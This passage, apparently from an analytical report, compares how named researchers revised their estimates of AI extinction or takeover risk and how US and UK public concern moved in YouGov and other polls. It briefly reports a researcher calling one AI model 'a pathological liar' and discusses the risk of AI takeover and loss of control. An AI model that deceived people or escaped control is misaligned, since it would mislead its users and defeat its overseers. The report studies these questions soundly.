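His new figures of 20% and 44% can't be compared directly with his original 33%, because both assume that AI gets past the point of no return. The 44% also covers far more than extinction. A direct comparison would suggest a large fall if it used the 20% and a rise if it used the 44%, which would also make him appear to have lowered his estimate and later raised it. None of the other cases is a genuine reversal either.

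The 2026 essay lists the surprising friendliness of language models among its arguments for optimism. That friendliness may well have reassured Alexander, but he gives no comparable before-and-after estimates to show by how much.

David Dalrymple's estimate fell much further. Transformer reported in January 2026 that he had cut it from 40–50% to 5–8%. By July 2026 it was below 5%, down from 70-something percent in 2022, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution. The 2022 figure is weak evidence because it appears only in retrospect, in an introduction that Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote, but the January figures are enough to count him among those who lowered their estimates.

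Dalrymple's reason is that he has questioned each new model for signs of wisdom and first found them in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. He wasn't reassured by language models in general, and calls OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar". He also thinks his evidence is too personal to pass on, and warns listeners not to change their own estimates just because he sounds convinced.

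His low number depends on what counts as doom. In the same interview, he calls the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable", though not necessarily bad. His answer to AI Impacts' question would be close to 100% if he considered this "permanent and severe disempowerment", but could be below 5% if he didn't.

### Three people who raised theirs

One XPT participant gave a 22% chance of extinction from AI during the tournament and wrote in 2023 that the figure would now probably be in the 30s. The tournament's results, which had changed Alexander's estimate, hardly affected this person's. This is the only case in which the first estimate certainly predates ChatGPT's release.

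Robins also counts as having raised his estimate, to 17.42%. He changed his method, but his estimate before any discount rose too, from about 37.5% to 42.22%.

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT. In September 2026, he joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Raj quotes him in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* as saying, "I now believe there is a meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". The word "now" suggests he had become more worried, but the quote doesn't include a numerical estimate.

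His other statements make a rough comparison possible. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. That year he also gave a 15% chance that very advanced AI would arrive by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, according to Patel, in *Paul Christiano*. If a takeover requires such AI and is equally likely whenever it arrives, his implied estimate for a takeover by 2030 was

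0.15 × 0.22 ≈ 3%.

In a second interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. His estimate of the risk by 2030 must be at least that high. In 2023, that estimate would have been only 7.5%, even if he had thought that very early arrival would make a takeover 50% likely.

"More like 10% than 1%" is too vague for an exact comparison, but Christiano clearly describes an increase. He says that a hypothetical risk at some point in the future has become a severe one within 6–12 months. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he explains that AI has progressed much faster than he expected.

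Christiano's view of how dangerous a careless approach would be has hardly changed. In a lecture that month, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he put the chance of a takeover at about a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. In 2023, he had said 50% for AI built without any effort to avoid a takeover. His 22% from 2023 assumed realistic efforts to prevent one, so the coin flip doesn't mean that his estimate has more than doubled. For realistic policies, he now calls the risk "exceptionally high" but gives no number.

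| Person | First estimate | Later estimate | Outcome | Direction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 33%, before XPT's results | 20–25%, 2023 | Extinction from AI | Down | XPT's low forecasts |
| David Dalrymple | 40–50%, before January 2026 | 5–8%, January 2026 | Extinction from AI | Down | Signs of wisdom in newer models |
| XPT participant | 22%, 2022 | In the 30s, 2023 | Extinction from AI | Up | None given |
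| Robins | 3.38%, about a year earlier | 17.42%, 2026 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Up | New method, some new evidence |
| Paul Christiano | About 3%, 2023 (implied) | Around 10% or more, November 2026 | AI takeover by 2030 | Up | Faster progress than expected |

The five people in the table split three to two, as evenly as five people can, so the table doesn't suggest that either direction is more common.

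### How the count changes under other rules

A stricter rule would leave out small changes. In 2023, Christiano warned that he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days without having learned anything new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty. Counting only changes of at least a factor of two would exclude Alexander and the XPT participant, leaving one fall and two rises. Excluding Alexander is a little unfair, because he gave both of his numbers in one post and explained why he had changed his estimate.

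A looser rule would include people whose change is known only from a vague or second-hand report. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer is "a bit less worried" about AI than a couple of years before, which a commenter describes as a fall from 5% to 1%. The economist Noah Smith gave 0.1% in a debate with Shapira, who later presented him as having become more worried, partly because of AI agents. Including these two people would bring the count to three falls and four rises.

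The count becomes much more lopsided if it also includes mismatched statements. Matthew Barnett's argument that GPT-4 made specifying human values look easier would count as a fall, although thinking one problem is easier is not the same as giving a lower probability of disaster. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, would count as a rise because he now thinks enormous changes could come within months, although expecting advanced AI sooner is not the same as expecting a disaster. Hinton, Bengio, Hubinger and Jacob Coxon would count as rises because of their warnings. For consistency, Narayanan's estimate of zero would then have to count as a fall.

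| Rule | Lowered | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Only changes by a factor of two or more | 1 | 2 |
| Two dated statements about the same outcome | 2 | 3 |
| Vague and second-hand reports as well | 3 | 4 |
| Mismatched and single statements as well | 5 | 9 |

Hearsay could add more people to the last row. In 2023, one forum user claimed to know "a lot of people" whose estimates had risen in the previous few months. That could be true, but nobody can check how many people the user meant or whether any are already in the table.

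### Why the table can't give a rate

The number of people in the table depends on how many changed their minds and on how many of those said so in public. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 researchers lowered their estimates, 100 raised theirs and 700 kept them the same. If 1% of the first group and 3% of the second announce it, the public record contains

200 × 0.01 = 2 people who went down, and

100 × 0.03 = 3 people who went up.

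That is the same split as in the table, although twice as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The split could equally come from 20 people who lowered their estimates, 10% of whom said so, and 300 who raised theirs, 1% of whom said so. The table also has no denominator, because it leaves out the 700 people who didn't change their minds.

Willingness to speak probably differs between groups and over time. A change of mind makes a better story than a stable opinion. The Cognitive Revolution put Dalrymple's fall to 5% in the episode title and praised him for changing his mind so publicly. Christiano's warning was newsworthy partly because, as Chivers points out, he had long believed that AI could progress gradually and safely. Extreme numbers also attract attention without a revision, which is how Narayanan's zero became a headline.

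Most people have never published an estimate, so nobody would notice if they halved theirs. Even the records of people who have published estimates have gaps. Christiano, for example, worked for the US government from 2024 to 2026 and has published little in recent years. If he became less worried in 2024 and more worried in 2026, the table would show only the overall rise.

Statements also cluster around events. Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*. Christiano's statement came within about a day of the post, and Hubinger and Hinton gave their figures that same week. They probably didn't all reach their views in those few days. Christiano says his forecasts of AI progress already looked too slow a year earlier.

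The views that get attention can also change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk seemed to him to become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He thinks the mood then swung towards AI's opportunities. If he is right, people who had become more worried were easier to find in 2023 than in 2025, regardless of how the average estimate changed. Amodei runs an AI company and had his own reasons to dislike some of those voices, but the September 2026 cluster shows how quickly attention can shift.

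"A small number of outspoken people" therefore describes those who publicly raised their estimates as well as those who lowered them. The phrase fits Alexander, Dalrymple and Christiano best. The XPT participant mentioned raising their estimate only in an online comment, and many others may have raised or lowered theirs without posting one.

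## Why public concern rose, and whether expert estimates really stayed flat

The common summary of opinion since ChatGPT, that the public became more worried about AI while experts did not, is roughly right for 2022 to 2023. Over the following year, however, Americans became less concerned about AI ending the human race, while machine learning researchers' average risk estimate rose slightly. Public concern has risen again since the end of 2024, but the latest AI Impacts survey dates from that December, so nobody knows whether researchers' estimates have risen too.

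### Public concern fell before it rose

Few polls about AI repeat a question in the same words, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* On extinction, the best series comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov first asked this on 3 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release (YouGov, 2023), and asked it again that November (YouGov, 2023). Later results include one from late 2024, reported by the marketing site MarketingProfs, two from 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and one from spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

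| Date | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Sampling luck can't easily explain either the fall or the rise. YouGov's polls of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of about four points, so the fall from April 2023 to December 2024 is 10 ± 4 points. The rise from then to April 2026 is

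9 ± √(4² + 3.8²) ≈ 9 ± 5.5 points.

The low result from December 2024 was probably not a chance result, because the next poll was almost the same. Public concern has risen since then, but over the full three years from April 2023 the change is −1 ± 4 points, so whether the series shows a rise depends on the starting date.

The starting point could have been unusually high, because the first poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in AI development, and it mentioned their fears just before the question on extinction. After readers criticised this, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people a few days later. It moved the question about a pause to after the one on extinction, dropped another about AI overtaking human intelligence, and let people say that AI couldn't possibly end humanity. The total was 46% again, so the order of the questions probably doesn't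 matter much, although the effects of the changes could have cancelled out.

In surveys of researchers, a net shift can come from a change in who answers. This is less of a problem with YouGov's surveys, because YouGov weights its samples to represent the adult population, which changes little in twenty months. If the samples are representative, a net fall of ten points means that at least a tenth of American adults stopped being concerned. At the low end of the margin of error, it would be 6%, or roughly 15 million people. Nobody asked these people for a probability, so they can't be counted as having lowered their estimates, but they are by far the largest group known to have become less worried after ChatGPT.

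YouGov's American series has no results from before ChatGPT's release, but since 2016 the company has also asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023.

Two other repeated questions are about AI in general. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in mid-2026. Those two figures don't show when the rise happened. In March 2026, 55% of respondents told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026). Neither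 question mentions extinction, so a rise in either could come entirely from people who dislike chatbots or fear for their jobs.

### The claim fits only the first year

The table compares the changes in public concern with the mean answers to AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment.

| Period | Public | Machine learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | Britons who name AI as a likely cause of extinction: 7% to 17% | 15.7% to 16.2% |
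| Late 2023 to December 2024 | Americans concerned about extinction by AI: 43% to 36% | 16.2% to 18.3% |
| December 2024 to April 2026 | Americans concerned about extinction by AI: 36% to 45% | No survey |

Even in the first period, the rise in the British public's worry was limited. The share of Britons who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at 9–11%, so opinion changed more about what might cause human extinction than about whether it would happen. A respondent could also add AI as a third choice while considering it very unlikely. But some evidently took the danger more seriously, because the share who wanted the government to have contingency plans for robots and AI rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%.

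It is also less certain that the researchers' estimates stayed flat, because the 2022 sample was small and their answers to the question about long-run impact fell. Either way, their answers don't show a jump like the one in the British answers.

Between late 2023 and December 2024, the pattern reversed. The share of concerned Americans fell by 7 ± 5 points, while the researchers' mean estimate rose by 2 ± 2. The dates are almost the same, since both groups answered in autumn 2023 and again about a year later. The researchers work in many countries, so polls from each of those countries would allow a better comparison, but these results give little support to the idea that the public panicked while experts stayed calm.

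The claim that expert estimates stayed flat has become popular again because public concern has risen since December 2024. No survey of researchers covers the same period, and the warnings from individual researchers in September 2026 can't substitute for one.

### "Somewhat likely" is not a probability

The polls that make headlines are mostly one-off surveys, which can't show a trend. In a Yahoo News poll of 1,770 adults on 23–27 October 2025 (YouGov, 2025), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Two more polls followed the warnings of September 2026, one for Politico (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026) and one by Quinnipiac (Quinnipiac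 University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

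The share almost halved between the first and second polls, then nearly tripled by the last. American opinion can't have swung that much within a year, so most of the variation must come from the wording. People agree much more readily that AI *could* threaten humanity than that it is likely to wipe humanity out. SmarterArticles says the warnings of September 2026 changed the numbers, but Politico's poll can't show this because its question has no earlier result to compare with.

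The trend in public concern depends on which polls are compared. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 44% considered AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, so the 53% from October 2025 looks like a clear rise. But WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov in August 2023 that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Compared with those figures, Quinnipiac's 73% looks like no change or a slight fall.

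Answers in words also don't show what probability people have in mind. One person may call a 10% chance of extinction "somewhat likely" because the stakes are so high, while another uses the phrase only for chances above 50%. "Concerned" is even vaguer, because someone can be very concerned about an outcome they give a 1% chance, or unconcerned about one they give a 30% chance because they don't expect to live to see it.

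Whether researchers are less worried than the public depends on what probability people mean by "somewhat likely". In December 2024, 51% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least 25%. If "somewhat likely" starts at 10%, the share of researchers who are worried is about the same as the public's in the Yahoo News poll. If it starts at 25%, the share is about half the public's. Americans are probably more likely than researchers to think catastrophe is very likely, although people use "almost certain" loosely too. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", whereas in 2022, 9% of researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 50% chance.

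Asking for numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. The experiment with example odds, mentioned earlier, was a side study of XPT that surveyed college graduates. Estimates from the two ways of answering differed by a factor of almost a million, which is nearly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

The most likely reason is that most people have no number in mind until someone asks. People tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Someone who has just read that the chance of death by lightning is 1 in 300,000, and who thinks extinction is less likely than that, has to answer below 0.0004%. The study changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show which answers were closer to what people believed.

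Numerical forecasts can even make the public look less worried than the experts. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also put its question about a smaller AI disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050) to the public. The median answer was 35%, well below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. The median expert also thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 50% chance of coming by 2035. This implies a probability of about

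0.62 × 0.50 = 31%

by that date. The experts therefore saw almost as much risk by 2035 as the public did by 2050.

This result is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the Yahoo News poll. If the 53% who called the destruction of humanity somewhat or very likely all meant a probability above 50%, then more than half of the public should also have given a chance above 50% to AI killing 50 people, since destroying humanity would include that. But the median was 35%. Some respondents may have expected the destruction to come after 2050, and the samples were different, but many people must also use "somewhat likely" for fairly low probabilities.

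Differences in question format can therefore explain much of the gap between the public's answers and the experts'. But they can't explain why YouGov's series fell by ten points and rose by nine, as long as the wording and answer options stayed the same. They could create a false trend only if a pollster changed formats between surveys or a reader combined different polls.

### News coverage and prominent warnings

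The British jump is the best evidence that news coverage can change public concern. It came in the months when ChatGPT became famous and senior AI researchers signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. AI was the only cause of extinction that more people chose than in the previous year, whereas a general rise in pessimism should have increased other causes too.

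The fall in the United States after April 2023 also fits this explanation, since the effect of a news story usually fades. The fall may have started between YouGov's two polls that month. Support for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development was 69% in the first poll and 61% about a week later, when the second repeated the question in the same words. But only about 330 people saw that version, so the margin of error is around six points, and the order of the questions had also changed.

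However, none of these polls recorded what respondents had read or watched, and some attitudes hardly changed during months of coverage. In mid-2023, 17% of Britons said their first thoughts about AI were about its apocalyptic potential. By the AI Safety Summit that November, the figure was 18%, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. About half of each sample thought first of effects on everyday life, such as on jobs.

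The warnings of September 2026 don't seem to have made Americans more negative about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's poll at the end of that month, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, though that question is a poor test of fear of extinction. Many also distrusted the people giving the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

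News coverage is still the best explanation for the rise in 2023 and the fall that followed. It could also explain why researchers' answers differed from the public's, since researchers have other sources of information about AI. It is a less convincing explanation for 2025, when concern rose six points between March and June without any event as prominent as the open letters of 2023.

### Liberals became much more worried

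Politics may account for part of the recent rise. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By about September 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. If liberals make up 30% of adults, their change alone would raise the national total by

0.30 × 19 ≈ 6 points.

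Liberals' concern rose by 19 points while conservatives' didn't change, which suggests that Americans weren't responding only to evidence about the technology. Liberals may have turned against AI partly because Donald Trump promotes it, or conservatives may have discounted the danger for the same reason. YouGov gives figures for only two dates, so we can't tell whether liberals' concern rose before or after he returned to office in January 2025.

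The political gap is smaller in other polls. Politico found that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship. Conservatives who say they are unconcerned may also be rejecting a cause they associate with their opponents, regardless of the probability they would bet on.

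This explanation can account for a change, but it does little to show why researchers' estimates differed from the public's. Many researchers live outside the United States, and no published survey breaks down their answers by political views.

### First-hand use of AI

In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This suggests that using a chatbot may have made people worry more because they saw how capable it was, rather than less because it seemed harmless.

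If using AI causes concern, concern should rise as more people try it. But there are too few new users for this to explain the recent rise. YouGov (2025) found that 30% of Americans never used AI tools in August 2025, and by April 2026 the figure was 26%. Even if all of those new users had gone from the non-users' level of concern to the frequent users', the national total would have risen by only

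0.04 × (63 − 37) ≈ 1 point.

The share of non-users would have had to fall by about 35 points in sixteen months to account for the whole nine-point rise since December 2024.

The difference in 2023 may not have come from using AI. Adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 and over (60% against 30%), and younger people use AI more. In August 2025, 21% of people under 30 never used it, compared with 41% of the oldest group. People who never used AI were also less worried about some other causes of extinction, and using a chatbot should have no effect on those worries.

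By 2025, regular AI users had become more optimistic than Americans overall about AI's effects on society. In June, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected those effects to be positive and 27% expected them to be negative, while 47% of all Americans expected them to be negative. The following March, 62% of people who had seen AI in use but never tried it expected its effects to be mostly or entirely negative, according to YouGov (2026). People who already like AI may be more likely to use it, so these figures don't prove that using AI reassures people.

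People can also like current AI tools and still fear later ones. In late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults. Concern fell in 2024 and rose in 2025, although people were presumably gaining experience with language models in both years. That pattern is hard to explain if such experience generally calms fears of extinction.

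First-hand use could in principle explain a change in either direction. Judging by the figures, it appears to explain little of this one and mostly helps explain differences between groups at a given time.

### Experts had heard the arguments before

An open letter about extinction could change the public's views a lot and experts' views hardly at all. It introduces the possibility to people who have never considered it, but researchers who have known the arguments for years learn at most that more of their colleagues accept them. The XPT results fit this explanation, since participants argued about the risk for four months and hardly changed their estimates.

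The explanation works less well for machine learning researchers. Only about a tenth of those who answered in 2023 had thought a great deal about the social impacts of advanced AI, so most can't have weighed the risk very carefully. Their forecast for high-level machine intelligence also moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so they were still learning from events. It would be strange if they had changed their minds about when such machines will arrive but had already settled on how dangerous the machines will be.

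There is also little sign that the public was making up its mind about an unfamiliar idea. If it had been, the share of people who aren't sure how concerned they are should have shrunk, but it rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in April 2026.

Experts' earlier thinking about the risk can explain why their estimates stay steady when public concern jumps, but not why public concern jumped. It also can't explain the year when the researchers' mean estimate rose and public concern fell.

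### Worries about jobs and misinformation

Fear of extinction could also be part of a general dislike of AI. People who expect AI to take their jobs or flood the internet with fakes may tell pollsters they worry about human extinction too. CBS News found in September 2026 that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways.

YouGov's repeated questions are a better test because they show which worries rose together. The figures for deepfakes, dependency, creativity and face-to-face contact include only people who are "very concerned".

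| | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be negative | 40% | 47% | 46% |
| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Dependency on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |
| Workers concerned about their own job, hours or pay | – | 35% | 36% |

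Concern about extinction rose by six points in the spring of 2025, and four quite different worries rose by five points each. All five then changed little until April 2026. Americans are very unlikely to have found separate reasons to worry more about each of these things in the same three months, so they had probably become more negative about AI as a whole. The share who expected negative effects on society had already risen from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025.

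Worry about one's own job is a poor explanation for the rise in concern about extinction. It has stayed at about 35% since July 2023, while concern about extinction has fallen and risen again. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction was growing.

Expectations for the economy as a whole fit the rise in concern better. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Much of that rise may have come early in the period, because YouGov (2026) found no significant change on a similar question between September 2025 and February 2026. People seem to have become more pessimistic about what AI will do to the country without feeling more threatened at work.

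The timing can't show what caused what. Worry about deepfakes could have led people to worry about extinction, fear of extinction could have made deepfakes seem more sinister, or something else could have increased both. People also distinguish between dangers. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

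Spillover can explain a change in fear of extinction only when the other worries change too, as they did in early 2025. That may be one reason researchers' estimates moved so little between 2023 and December 2024. Their concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools from AI was already widespread and hardly changed over those fourteen months. It is unknown whether researchers had also become more negative about AI by the summer of 2025, because they were last surveyed a few months earlier.
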